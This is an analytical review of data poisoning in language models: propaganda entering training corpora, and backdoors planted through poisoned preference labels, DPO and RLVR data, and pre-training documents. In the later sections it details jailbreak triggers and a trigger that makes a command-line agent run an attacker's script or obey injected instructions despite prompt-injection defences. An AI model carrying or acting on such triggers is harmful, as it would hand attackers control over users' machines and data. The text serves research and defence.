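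Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025 and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned famous falsehoods that news outlets had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories from Pravda sites. The researchers asked each question from two cities, Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot and city:

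13 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 416 answers.

Only 21 of the answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those answers used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves.

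The links appeared almost entirely in answers to NewsGuard's questions (14) and the researchers' own obscure ones (20). Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. For example, no newspaper will have reported that an invented laboratory in a small Armenian town does not exist, so a search for it may find only the original false story. On this explanation, the chatbot cites Pravda because it finds no better source. Ordinary users would rarely see such answers, since they would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

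Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers. They believe that it chose obscure questions likely to get past chatbots' safeguards, and that it counted some answers as repeating disinformation even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. Without the rules, outsiders cannot check how many of the answers in the 33.5% had flagged the claim. Alyukov and colleagues call their own study preliminary. They asked 13 questions 32 times each, which shows how consistent the answers are but not how chatbots would answer other questions.

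The two explanations are more compatible than they appear. A data void explains why a false page reaches the user, but not why somebody published it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operation aimed at voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. The objection is reasonable, but a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at them.

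They also expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions. This seems wrong for poisoned training data, because in the laboratory poison works best on subjects the model has seen little else about. A successful attack through training would therefore also appear mainly on obscure questions, so the pattern they found is what we would expect under either explanation.

A better clue is that almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Microsoft had adopted OpenAI's GPT-4o for Copilot in 2024, so Copilot and ChatGPT may well have been running the same model in this test. If so, the difference between them came from search or from each company's instructions to the model, rather than from pre-training.

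### What audits in 2026 have found

NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false news claims of all kinds. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated a falsehood in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots in January, reported a rate of more than 28%. Only some of these claims come from governments, so the figures are a poor guide to the success of state propaganda.

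NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that looked only at propaganda. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well. In some products, the AI summaries above search results were less reliable, which again suggests that search is a weak point.

The NPR test reveals little about training data, though. The falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published its results at the end of August. Many of the falsehoods were probably too recent to be in any tested model's pre-training data. Audits that use recent news are useful for showing what users will see this month, but older claims would be a better test of training.

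### Has Pravda reached any model's weights?

DFRLab looked directly at the training data and found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has around two billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

DFRLab compares this with the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But unlike a rare trigger, a claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else in the training data about the war. The 40,000 pages also have to pass each developer's filters. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, should easily catch Pravda's near-copies of the same stories.

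To find out whether propaganda survives this processing, DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training. The researchers typed the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times during 2023. The model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian influence operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

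Technical accidents also affected which text Common Crawl collected. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Glassbridge's press releases were plain text, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War.

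None of this tests Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that Pravda will almost certainly skew future models, which goes well beyond its evidence. A model that can reproduce an RT article may still answer a question about the laboratories by saying that the story is false, because its training data also includes the rebuttals.

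### Poisoning, or a by-product of censorship?

A government's view can get into a model in three ways. The first is deliberate poisoning. Pravda is the leading candidate, but there is no strong evidence that it was meant to poison models or that it has affected any model's weights.

Propaganda written for people can also end up in a corpus by accident. The RT article is a clear example, as are most of the scripted Chinese newspaper articles, whose writers were addressing Chinese readers. Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence of governments trying to influence models this way, and describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". State outlets rarely charge readers, so crawlers can collect their articles more easily than those of paywalled newspapers.

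Censorship can slant a corpus, even one that contains no propaganda. When journalists cannot criticise a president, web text in their language contains less criticism of the president, and a model trained on that text learns from what remains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open multilingual model, gives this as a reason for filtering Russian-language text on certain topics more strictly than other text. Because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view, the amount of text supporting that view does not measure how many people agree with it.

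Only deliberate poisoning counts as data poisoning, but the difference may not matter to users. A Vietnamese student who asks about her government gets an answer that flatters it either way. The difference does matter to developers, who can block a propaganda network's addresses but cannot recover articles that nobody was allowed to publish. The Llama experiment suggests that censorship and propaganda both have an effect. General Chinese web text made the model more favourable to the government, and scripted news moved it further.

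States may also become more deliberate now that they know this. Waight and colleagues expect governments to try to influence models, if they are not doing so already. A government that controls its newspapers could order more articles, keep them free to read and let crawlers collect them, without needing secret websites.

### How to test for intent and effect

Proof that a propaganda operation meant to target language models would probably have to come from inside the operation, for example from a contract or a report to a client that counts appearances in training corpora. Its websites could provide weaker evidence. A site written only for human readers would have little reason to serve different text to AI companies' crawlers, or to list thousands of pages in its sitemap that no visitor could reach from the menus.

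Developers could measure the effect of Pravda's pages without knowing the intent behind them. They could train two small models on corpora that differ only in whether they include those pages, give both models the same post-training, and question them with search switched off. The questions should include claims that newspapers have debunked and claims that only Pravda has carried, since an effect is most likely for the second group.

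Outsiders would have to compare an older and a newer version of a commercial model, again without search. They would test both on false claims that Pravda began to spread between the two training cut-offs. The versions will differ in many other ways, so they would also need equally obscure falsehoods that Pravda never published. If the newer version agreed with Pravda's claims more often than the older one did, but showed no such increase for the other falsehoods, training data would be the likely reason. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles, released in October 2026, that could help researchers trace where claims first appeared.

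Waight and colleagues have already done much of the preparation for an experiment on China. Researchers could remove the 3.1 million matching documents from CulturaX, train one model on the full corpus and another on the rest, and ask both about the Chinese government. The difference between their answers would show how much official text matters at its actual frequency, which the Llama 2 experiment could not measure.

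## Can poisoned human feedback plant a hidden jailbreak?

Researchers have planted hidden jailbreaks by poisoning human feedback, but they needed more dishonest ratings than most attackers could supply. Most people who want harmful answers also have easier ways to get them. A dishonest annotator only has to mark the worse of two answers as the better one and, unlike a propagandist, does not have to write any of the answers that the model learns from.

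Rando and Tramèr (2023) introduced this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They wanted a secret word that would make an assistant comply with any harmful request but leave it safe for everyone who didn't know the word. The models they used are now several generations old, but later researchers still compare their own results with this paper's.

### How swapped labels reverse a reward model

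Rando and Tramèr based their attack on the way Anthropic collected a public preference dataset in 2022. Annotators wrote requests meant to provoke harmful behaviour, a model gave two answers to each, and the same annotator marked the less harmful answer as better. The dishonest annotator ends some requests with the secret word and, for those, marks the more harmful answer as better. The requests themselves do not look suspicious, because honest annotators write harmful requests too.

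To simulate the attack, the researchers took the dataset's roughly 42,500 pairs about harmlessness, added the word to a random selection of requests and swapped the labels on the answers.

Let *r*(*p*, *x*) be the reward model's score for an answer *x* to a request *p*. Let *s* be the safer of two answers, *h* the more harmful one and *t* the trigger. Honest labels teach the reward model that

*r*(*p*, *s*) > *r*(*p*, *h*),

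and the attacker wants the trigger to reverse the inequality:

*r*(*p* + *t*, *s*) < *r*(*p* + *t*, *h*).

During training, the software adjusts the reward model to reduce its error on each pair:

error = −log σ(score of the answer marked better − score of the other answer).

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. The error is 0.13 if the answer marked better scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In a poisoned pair, the annotator has marked *h* as better, so the reward model can reduce its error only by giving the harmful answer a higher score. Honest pairs do little to correct this because they lack the trigger.

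Rando and Tramèr then added the trigger to every request in a test set and counted how often the safer answer still got the higher score:

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The smaller model is normally right about 73% of the time, so a trigger that exactly reversed its ranking would make it right about 27% of the time. At a 5% poisoning rate, the reversal is almost complete. At 0.5%, the reward model does slightly worse than a coin toss, so the trigger mostly makes its ranking random rather than reversing it. On requests without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% at every poisoning rate, so a developer who tested only those requests would not have noticed the poisoning.

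The choice of trigger and of which pairs to poison mattered little at this stage. Six other triggers, one of them a single token, worked about as well. Poisoning the pairs with the most harmful answers was not consistently better than poisoning pairs at random.

### The assistant is harder to corrupt

A reward model never talks to users, so the attacker gains nothing until its scores have changed the assistant. In the reinforcement learning step, which reuses the annotators' requests, an algorithm called PPO adjusts the assistant to increase

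average score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has shifted the probabilities of the assistant's answers, and β sets the weight of the distance. This penalty stops the assistant from producing strange text that happens to score well.

Rando and Tramèr tested each finished assistant on 224 requests, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. For both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared only when they poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100. They found two ways to succeed with 3%. Running reinforcement learning for two passes through the data instead of one gave a weaker backdoor. Poisoning only requests about murder gave a backdoor that worked well on that topic but had limited effect on others.

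The attack is harder at this stage because the attacker no longer chooses the answers. If the assistant nearly always refuses, it rarely writes a harmful answer for the reward model to score highly. A low poisoning rate adds to the difficulty, since few requests contain the trigger. The extra reward for harmful answers may also be too small to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree.

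The researchers assumed that the developer uses the same requests to train the reward model and the assistant, which greatly helps the attacker. If the developer used fresh requests for the assistant, they would not contain the trigger, and the assistant might never learn what the trigger does. The researchers also assumed that nobody checked the labels.

It is unclear how the 5% would translate to a company's own dataset. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for earlier training stages, 2,100 swapped pairs might be enough in a much larger dataset. Rando and Tramèr lean towards the share mattering more, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%. But the second pass repeated the same requests instead of adding new ones, and Rando and Tramèr did not vary the size of the dataset. If the share matters more, an attack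 on a project with 100 equally productive annotators would need about five of them to agree on a trigger word.

The finished assistants were also not very good. In printed examples, the larger model with 5% poison answered yes when asked, with the trigger, whether to run over a person blocking the car. With 10% poison, both models answered several requests that lacked the trigger with only three dots. A user would have noticed this at once, but the average score on these requests held up because the clean reward model was trained to judge harmlessness, and three dots are harmless. The scores also do not distinguish between agreeing to a bad idea and supplying dangerous expertise, which is much harder.

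### Why reinforcement learning spread the backdoor

Once the backdoor worked, it generalized to requests and topics that did not appear in training. To find out why, Rando and Tramèr trained other models on the same poisoned data using only supervised fine-tuning, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. These models did not become harmful when the trigger appeared in new requests.

A likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular answers to particular requests, which it can do partly by memorising them. In reinforcement learning, the assistant tries many answers of its own. When the trigger is present, the answers that score highly have little in common except that they are harmful, so training strengthens a general tendency to comply. The reward model therefore makes the attack harder to start but broadens its effect if it succeeds.

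Later experiments show that fine-tuning can plant a jailbreak backdoor after all. Souly and colleagues did so with a few dozen examples. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing chatbots with five kinds of trigger. On average, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 complied with 10% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90% with it. In their setup, however, the attacker controls the whole training process.

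The disagreement seems to depend on how different the new requests are from the poisoned ones. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with a newer kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the assistant's answers to maths, science or coding problems, without a reward model or annotators. They used each method to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B with 200 poisoned examples. On requests similar to the poisoned ones, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 79% of the time and the model trained by reinforcement learning 69%. On harmful tasks for agents and requests for malicious code, which were unlike the poisoned examples, the fine-tuned model's rate fell to 39%, not far above the 22% for a model with no backdoor, while the other model's rate rose to 82%. Fine-tuning also made the model less safe without the trigger, a change that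 ordinary safety tests might reveal.

Developers now improve models' reasoning by training them on problems whose answers a program can check, and an attacker could publish a poisoned collection of these problems without working as an annotator. Guo and colleagues added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, without changing the checking program. On those prompts, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests and lost it for refusing. After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 60% to 76% of requests containing the trigger, up from 9% to 25% before. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference.

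The attack also worked on a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and longer reasoning did not lower the success rate. The attack succeeded 83% of the time when the model reasoned for fewer than 500 tokens and 87% of the time when it reasoned for more than 1,500.

This attack needs a trigger made of lengthy instructions, which Guo and colleagues concede is easier to detect than a single word. Harmful requests would also stand out more in a collection of maths problems than in a dataset about harmlessness. Guo and colleagues also tried poisoning a reward model for comparison and found it the hardest of the three methods to make work, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's 2023 findings.

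### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, so an attacker might expect the labels to have more influence. It uses the same error formula as a reward model, but calculates the score from the assistant's own probabilities:

score = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before training).

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on the same dataset, again by adding a trigger and swapping labels. In its best-known result, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr had needed, but only if the attacker could choose those pairs with great care. Reese and colleagues repeat the figure as a sign that DPO is surprisingly easy to poison.

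To choose which pairs to swap, the researchers first trained a clean copy of the model on the whole dataset, then picked the pairs on which it favoured the honest answer most strongly. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the answers were when the trigger was present. The answers came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 after five passes through the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen using the clean model |
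|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Carefully chosen poison at 0.5% worked as well as random poison at 4%. Random poison at 0.5% had no visible effect, so DPO was about as hard to poison with random pairs as PPO. The drop between 4% and 5% suggests the ratings are noisy.

An annotator who sees only their own pairs cannot pick out the most influential ones in the dataset. A publisher who has the whole dataset can, but doesn't know which model a customer will train. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether the same pairs would be influential for different models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. *DPOison-VL* has since extended the search for influential pairs to models that process images as well as text, and *Policy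 Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives theoretical limits on how few pairs an attacker would need.

The trigger makes such small amounts possible. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, to make the assistant harmful for everybody, they needed to poison about 25% of the pairs, even when they selected them carefully. Without a trigger, every honest label in the dataset counteracts the poisoned ones.

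Another obstacle may be that a model can learn to prefer the attacker's answers in training but still rarely write them itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports training two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, using a set-up adapted from POISONBENCH. Afterwards the models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but only 30% and 7% of their own answers to new prompts were what the attacker wanted.

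This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose training makes the attacker's answer ten times less likely and the honest answer a thousand times less likely. The attacker's answer now has the higher score and the error has fallen, but the model is less likely to write that answer than before. An attacker who checked only which answer scored higher would greatly overestimate how well the attack worked.

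### Annotators and ordinary users

A dishonest annotator might be able to get bad labels accepted. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., describes a programme in which Scale AI was hired to have experts train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning, and many of them still got paid. They were cheating for money, and the account doesn't show that their work reached a finished model. But swapped labels are harder to spot than gibberish, because each one could be an honest mistake.

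Users outnumber annotators, and companies train on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI later said that this and other changes may together have made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. In a passage highlighted by Willison (2025), the company adds that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

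This was an accident, but it shows that users' ratings can help change a leading product in a way its maker did not intend. The ratings came from ChatGPT's ordinary users, many of whom presumably liked being agreed with, so the incident is not evidence that a small group could do the same.

The best evidence on attacks by a single malicious user comes from Hillel and colleagues, who used up-votes to plant false financial news as well as the imaginary wag. In multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the model picked the false headline rose from 34% to 81%. The rate was still 73% with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. As with the wag, though, the model gave its old answers to open-ended questions, except after far larger amounts of poison.

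To measure how much being only a user limits the attacker, Hillel and colleagues also wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, as a contractor might. The model then repeated the falsehoods in 93% of open answers. A user instead has to rely on the model to state the falsehood when told to choose at random. GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, so this step also works on a much stronger model than the one they trained. The training method matters too. With DPO, the model gave the planted claim about the wag in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones.

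They did not try to plant a jailbreak, which may be harder. A model may say that an imaginary animal exists, but it will usually refuse a harmful request, and a user cannot up-vote an answer the model does not give. A user who wants to plant a jailbreak this way therefore needs one that already works. Some users reward jailbroken answers without meaning to plant one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone gives positive feedback after a jailbreak succeeds. A company that trained on conversations like this without filtering them could weaken its own safety training, but this would not give anyone a secret word that triggers harmful answers.

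### What is a secret word worth?

Guo and colleagues compared a jailbreak backdoor with ordinary jailbreaks. They tried three published jailbreak methods, PAIR, TAP and PAP, on Qwen2.5-7B before and after poisoning. In these methods, another language model rewrites the harmful request. The figures are the shares of requests in three standard test sets for which a judging model counted the attack as successful.

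| Model and method | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, plain request | 2% | 23% | 17% |
| Clean model, PAIR | 49% | 57% | 62% |
| Clean model, TAP | 54% | 60% | 67% |
| Clean model, PAP | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Poisoned model, trigger only | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Poisoned model, trigger and PAP | 90% | 73% | 96% |

The trigger did slightly better than PAIR and TAP, but PAP, without any poisoning, clearly beat it on two of the three test sets. An attacker who corrupted the training data would have gained little over someone using a published method. The trigger was more useful when combined with PAP, with success reaching 90% or more on two of the sets. Part of the trigger's effect may come from the instructions it contains, because it raised the clean model's score on JailbreakBench from 2% to 18%.

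The backdoor is more useful to an attacker when the model would otherwise refuse most harmful requests. The Llama 2 model that Li and colleagues tested complied with 10% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90% with it. Mistral 7B already complied with 84% before poisoning. After poisoning, it complied with 89% when the trigger was present, so the attacker gained five percentage points.

Anyone can download Mistral 7B and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor their requests or close their account. Other open models refuse more often, but users can fine-tune the refusals away. For most harmful purposes, an open model is more useful than a secret word that unlocks a commercial chatbot. A backdoor in a commercial model is worth having only for requests that open models answer badly and the commercial model answers well.

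Within that narrower field, a secret word has advantages. It can work at the first attempt, whereas jailbreak methods often need many tries, and each failed try gives the provider a chance to notice. A secret word is also easier to keep secret. People share ordinary jailbreaks, and companies then train their models to resist them, but nobody is likely to type an unusual word by chance, and a company can't train against a word it has never heard of. *GREAT* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a type of emotional message instead of a fixed word. It responds to many natural phrasings, but this also means strangers can set it off by accident and expose it.

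Even if the trigger word is secret, the provider can see the conversations that use it. Many providers run separate software that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, and a backdoor in the assistant doesn't affect that software. An investigator who read a few of the flagged conversations would see the same odd word in all of them. The company could quickly block the word without retraining anything. It could also search its preference data to find out which annotators had typed the word. An annotator whose employer has their name and bank details therefore takes a much greater risk than someone who plants text on an anonymous website.

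This also limits what the attacker can sell. The seller can easily demonstrate that a trigger works before a buyer pays, but can't stop the buyer from leaking it, reselling it or using it carelessly. A cautious seller would keep the trigger secret and sell answers instead, which would look much like a criminal service built on ordinary jailbreaks or an open model. Customers would have no reason to care how the service gets its answers, as long as they are good.

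The strongest reason to plant a backdoor is to keep access after other methods stop working. Annotators have an advantage here over people who poison web pages. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, safety training seems to have removed a jailbreak planted in pre-training, whereas annotators poison the safety training itself. The access may still be short-lived, because companies replace their models often. It would carry over to a new model only if the company trained that model on the same preference data.

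To benefit from a hidden jailbreak, an attacker would need several annotators on the same project, patience, and a use for answers that no free model could give. An intelligence agency might meet those conditions. It would also have to expect ordinary jailbreaks to become scarce soon, because it would have to submit the poisoned ratings before the model is trained, while ordinary jailbreaks still work.

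## Can a planted trigger turn someone else's assistant against its user?

In laboratory experiments, researchers have trained agents to run an attacker's command or leak their user's data when a trigger appears. This takes far more poisoned training data than making a chatbot produce gibberish, and an attacker can often get the same result with prompt injection.

Poisoned training data can make prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an agent reads, more reliable. The attacker can train a whole behaviour into the model, so that the text later needs to contain only a trigger. Alternatively, the poison can make the model more likely to obey instructions in whatever it reads, which lets the attacker choose those instructions later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that a backdoor in an agent can affect its plans, commands and memory as well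 as the text it writes.

### A command stored in the weights

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning the pre-training data alone could plant such a behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Then they turned each one into a command-line agent, which answers a request by writing commands for the user's computer to run. The post-training data was all clean and consisted of about 144,000 example conversations, 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning.

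The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed once the model is trained, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time. The attacker could start with a script that only reports which machines it has reached, then change it a month later to copy passwords.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters that ordinary text does not contain, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read. The researchers imitated this by adding a snippet containing the string, such as a chat message or part of a log, to an unrelated request. The second was any file path that includes the name of a particular AI company. Such paths could easily exist on that company's own computers, so an employee might set off the backdoor just by mentioning a folder, without the attacker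 planting anything after the model was trained.

The table shows the results after all post-training, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training data. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text: per try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
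| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

### What 32 tries measure

The figure of 92.7% is the paper's headline result. For each of about 1,000 requests, Hu and colleagues had the agent answer 32 times, and counted the request as a success if at least one answer contained the attacker's command. This measure can make a weak backdoor look strong. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, then

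1 − (1 − *p*)^32 = 0.927,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.08. A backdoor that worked only 8% of the time would therefore be enough to produce the headline. If the chance differs between requests, the average has to be higher than 8%, because extra tries add almost nothing on requests where the backdoor nearly always works.

The researchers report in an appendix that the true average was 50.9%, so the largest agent wrote the attacker's command about half the time it encountered the ordinary-text trigger. The 32-try measure overstates the attack's success more for the rare string, where the rate drops from 10.5% to 1.8% for a single try.

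Hu and colleagues chose the measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a thief who doesn't care which user is the victim. A failed try also does the thief little harm, because the agent carries on with its work. The per-try figure matters more for an intruder who expects one particular employee to make one particular request.

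The researchers searched the answers for the command but did not run it. They used another model to check whether a sample of the commands would download and run the script. It classified 98.5% of the commands triggered by ordinary text, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, as working.

Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and a real attacker would get only one run, which someone else would choose. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-try figure ranged from 24% to 84%.

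### Was it the trigger or the request?

The two triggers are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. The requests with the ordinary-text trigger asked the agent to set something up. The printed example mentions a remote set-up script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The requests with the rare string concerned files, logs and disks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. This difference may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

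Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command. It appeared in none of their answers to a standard set of command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of their answers to the rare-string requests with the string removed. Models trained without poison never wrote it at all. But neither test included set-up requests with a different company's name in the path. An agent that had learned to give the attacker's command for any remote set-up might therefore pass both tests, though real users would soon expose it. The poisoned agent did learn more than a list of paths, because it reacted to new paths containing the company's name as often as to those in the poison.

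### Stating a rule or acting it out

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, similar to those Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments on gibberish and prompt stealing. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated as fact that the command belongs with the trigger.

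Stating the rule worked much better than imitating conversations. In the largest model, the 32-try figure for ordinary text was 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with imitated conversations. For the rare string, it was 10.5% with stated rules and almost zero with imitated conversations. This is surprising, because the imitated conversations look more like what the finished agent will encounter.

The researchers suggest that the model learns a habit of replying from an imitated conversation, and that thousands of clean conversations in post-training then overwrite this habit. They suggest that it learns a stated rule as a fact about the world, which post-training doesn't contradict. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the earlier evidence that planted behaviour lasts when later training doesn't target it.

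This also makes the poison harder to filter out. Imitated conversations contain chat-format markers that a filter can look for, while a technical note with one odd sentence resembles millions of harmless pages. Rewriting web text before training might not help much either, because most of the planted claims that Graf and colleagues tested kept their meaning when rewritten. But this kind of attack also needs the server's address to remain exactly the same after rewriting, and nobody has tested whether it would.

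### Two hundred and fifty documents were too few

A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare string and the largest model, in single runs:

| Poisoned documents | Share of the corpus | At least once in 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

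As the researchers stress, the backdoor never quite disappeared, but at 0.07% the agent obeyed about once in 1,400 encounters with the trigger. The result for 2,500 documents is higher than the one for 50,000, which the researchers attribute to chance.

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried the same number in five combinations of model and trigger, including the largest model with ordinary text, and the command never appeared. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker who relied on public comment sections would have to try about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents into a corpus and about 380 million to get 500,000.

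More clean data may dilute this kind of poison, although the evidence is limited. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents scored 20.8% on the 32-try measure. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%. The 20.8% figure comes from a single run, so it could be luck.

However, the attack grew stronger with model size in every comparison, and frontier models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to check. They also do not know whether the backdoor would survive the extra phase of training on high-quality text that many developers now add between pre-training and post-training. They planted only a fixed command, and leave open whether poisoning could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer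 it is running on.

### A password for injected instructions

An attacker who plants a fixed command has to choose it in advance, perhaps a year before anyone uses the model. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that tested the trigger glasses) planted a more flexible trigger. The model obeys whatever instruction the trigger marks and ignores the user's request.

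The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. The instructions in the poisoned examples were harmless. They then used two published methods to train the models to resist prompt injection. StruQ trains a model on examples in which the correct answer follows the user and ignores an instruction buried in the data. SecAlign uses preference pairs in which the answer that obeys the buried instruction is marked as worse.

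In one test, the buried instruction was to give the user a link to a phishing site. On Llama-3-8B, the strongest ordinary injection succeeded every time before the defensive training, 39% of the time after StruQ and never after SecAlign. With the trigger, the injection succeeded every time before the defensive training and after StruQ, and 98% of the time after SecAlign. The backdoor survived because the defensive training contained many buried instructions but never the trigger.

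The results were weaker when the developer's instructions told the model to keep a password secret. After the defensive training, models given the trigger revealed the password in 59% to 89% of tests. For Mistral-7B after SecAlign, the trigger raised the rate only from 56% with the best ordinary injection to 63%.

Whether the attack survived later training depended on the number of poisoned examples. Cutting the number to 500 made no clear difference on the phishing test. With 100, the attack on one of the models, Qwen2-7B, worked about 70% of the time before StruQ and about 7% afterwards. An attacker who tested a small number of examples on a copy of the model, without the developer's later training, could greatly overestimate how well the attack would work.

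To plant this backdoor, an attacker needs access to fine-tuning data, whereas Hu and colleagues needed access only to the web. No one has yet shown that an outsider could plant this more flexible backdoor through pre-training.

### Weakening resistance without a password

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, used no secret trigger. Each of their poisoned preference pairs contained two requests joined in the style of a prompt injection, and marked the answer to the injected request as the better one. They aimed to make the model vulnerable to prompt injection however the attacker phrased it. They used models from 2023 and 2024.

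They took 1,000 pairs from a public dataset and added 100 poisoned ones, which they call a 10% poisoning rate. Then they trained four open chatbots with DPO and tested them on 49 combinations of a user's task and an injected task, such as spotting spam or correcting grammar. Scores run from 0 to 1. The strict measure requires the model to complete the injected task correctly and drop the user's task, while the loose measure only requires it to complete the injected task.

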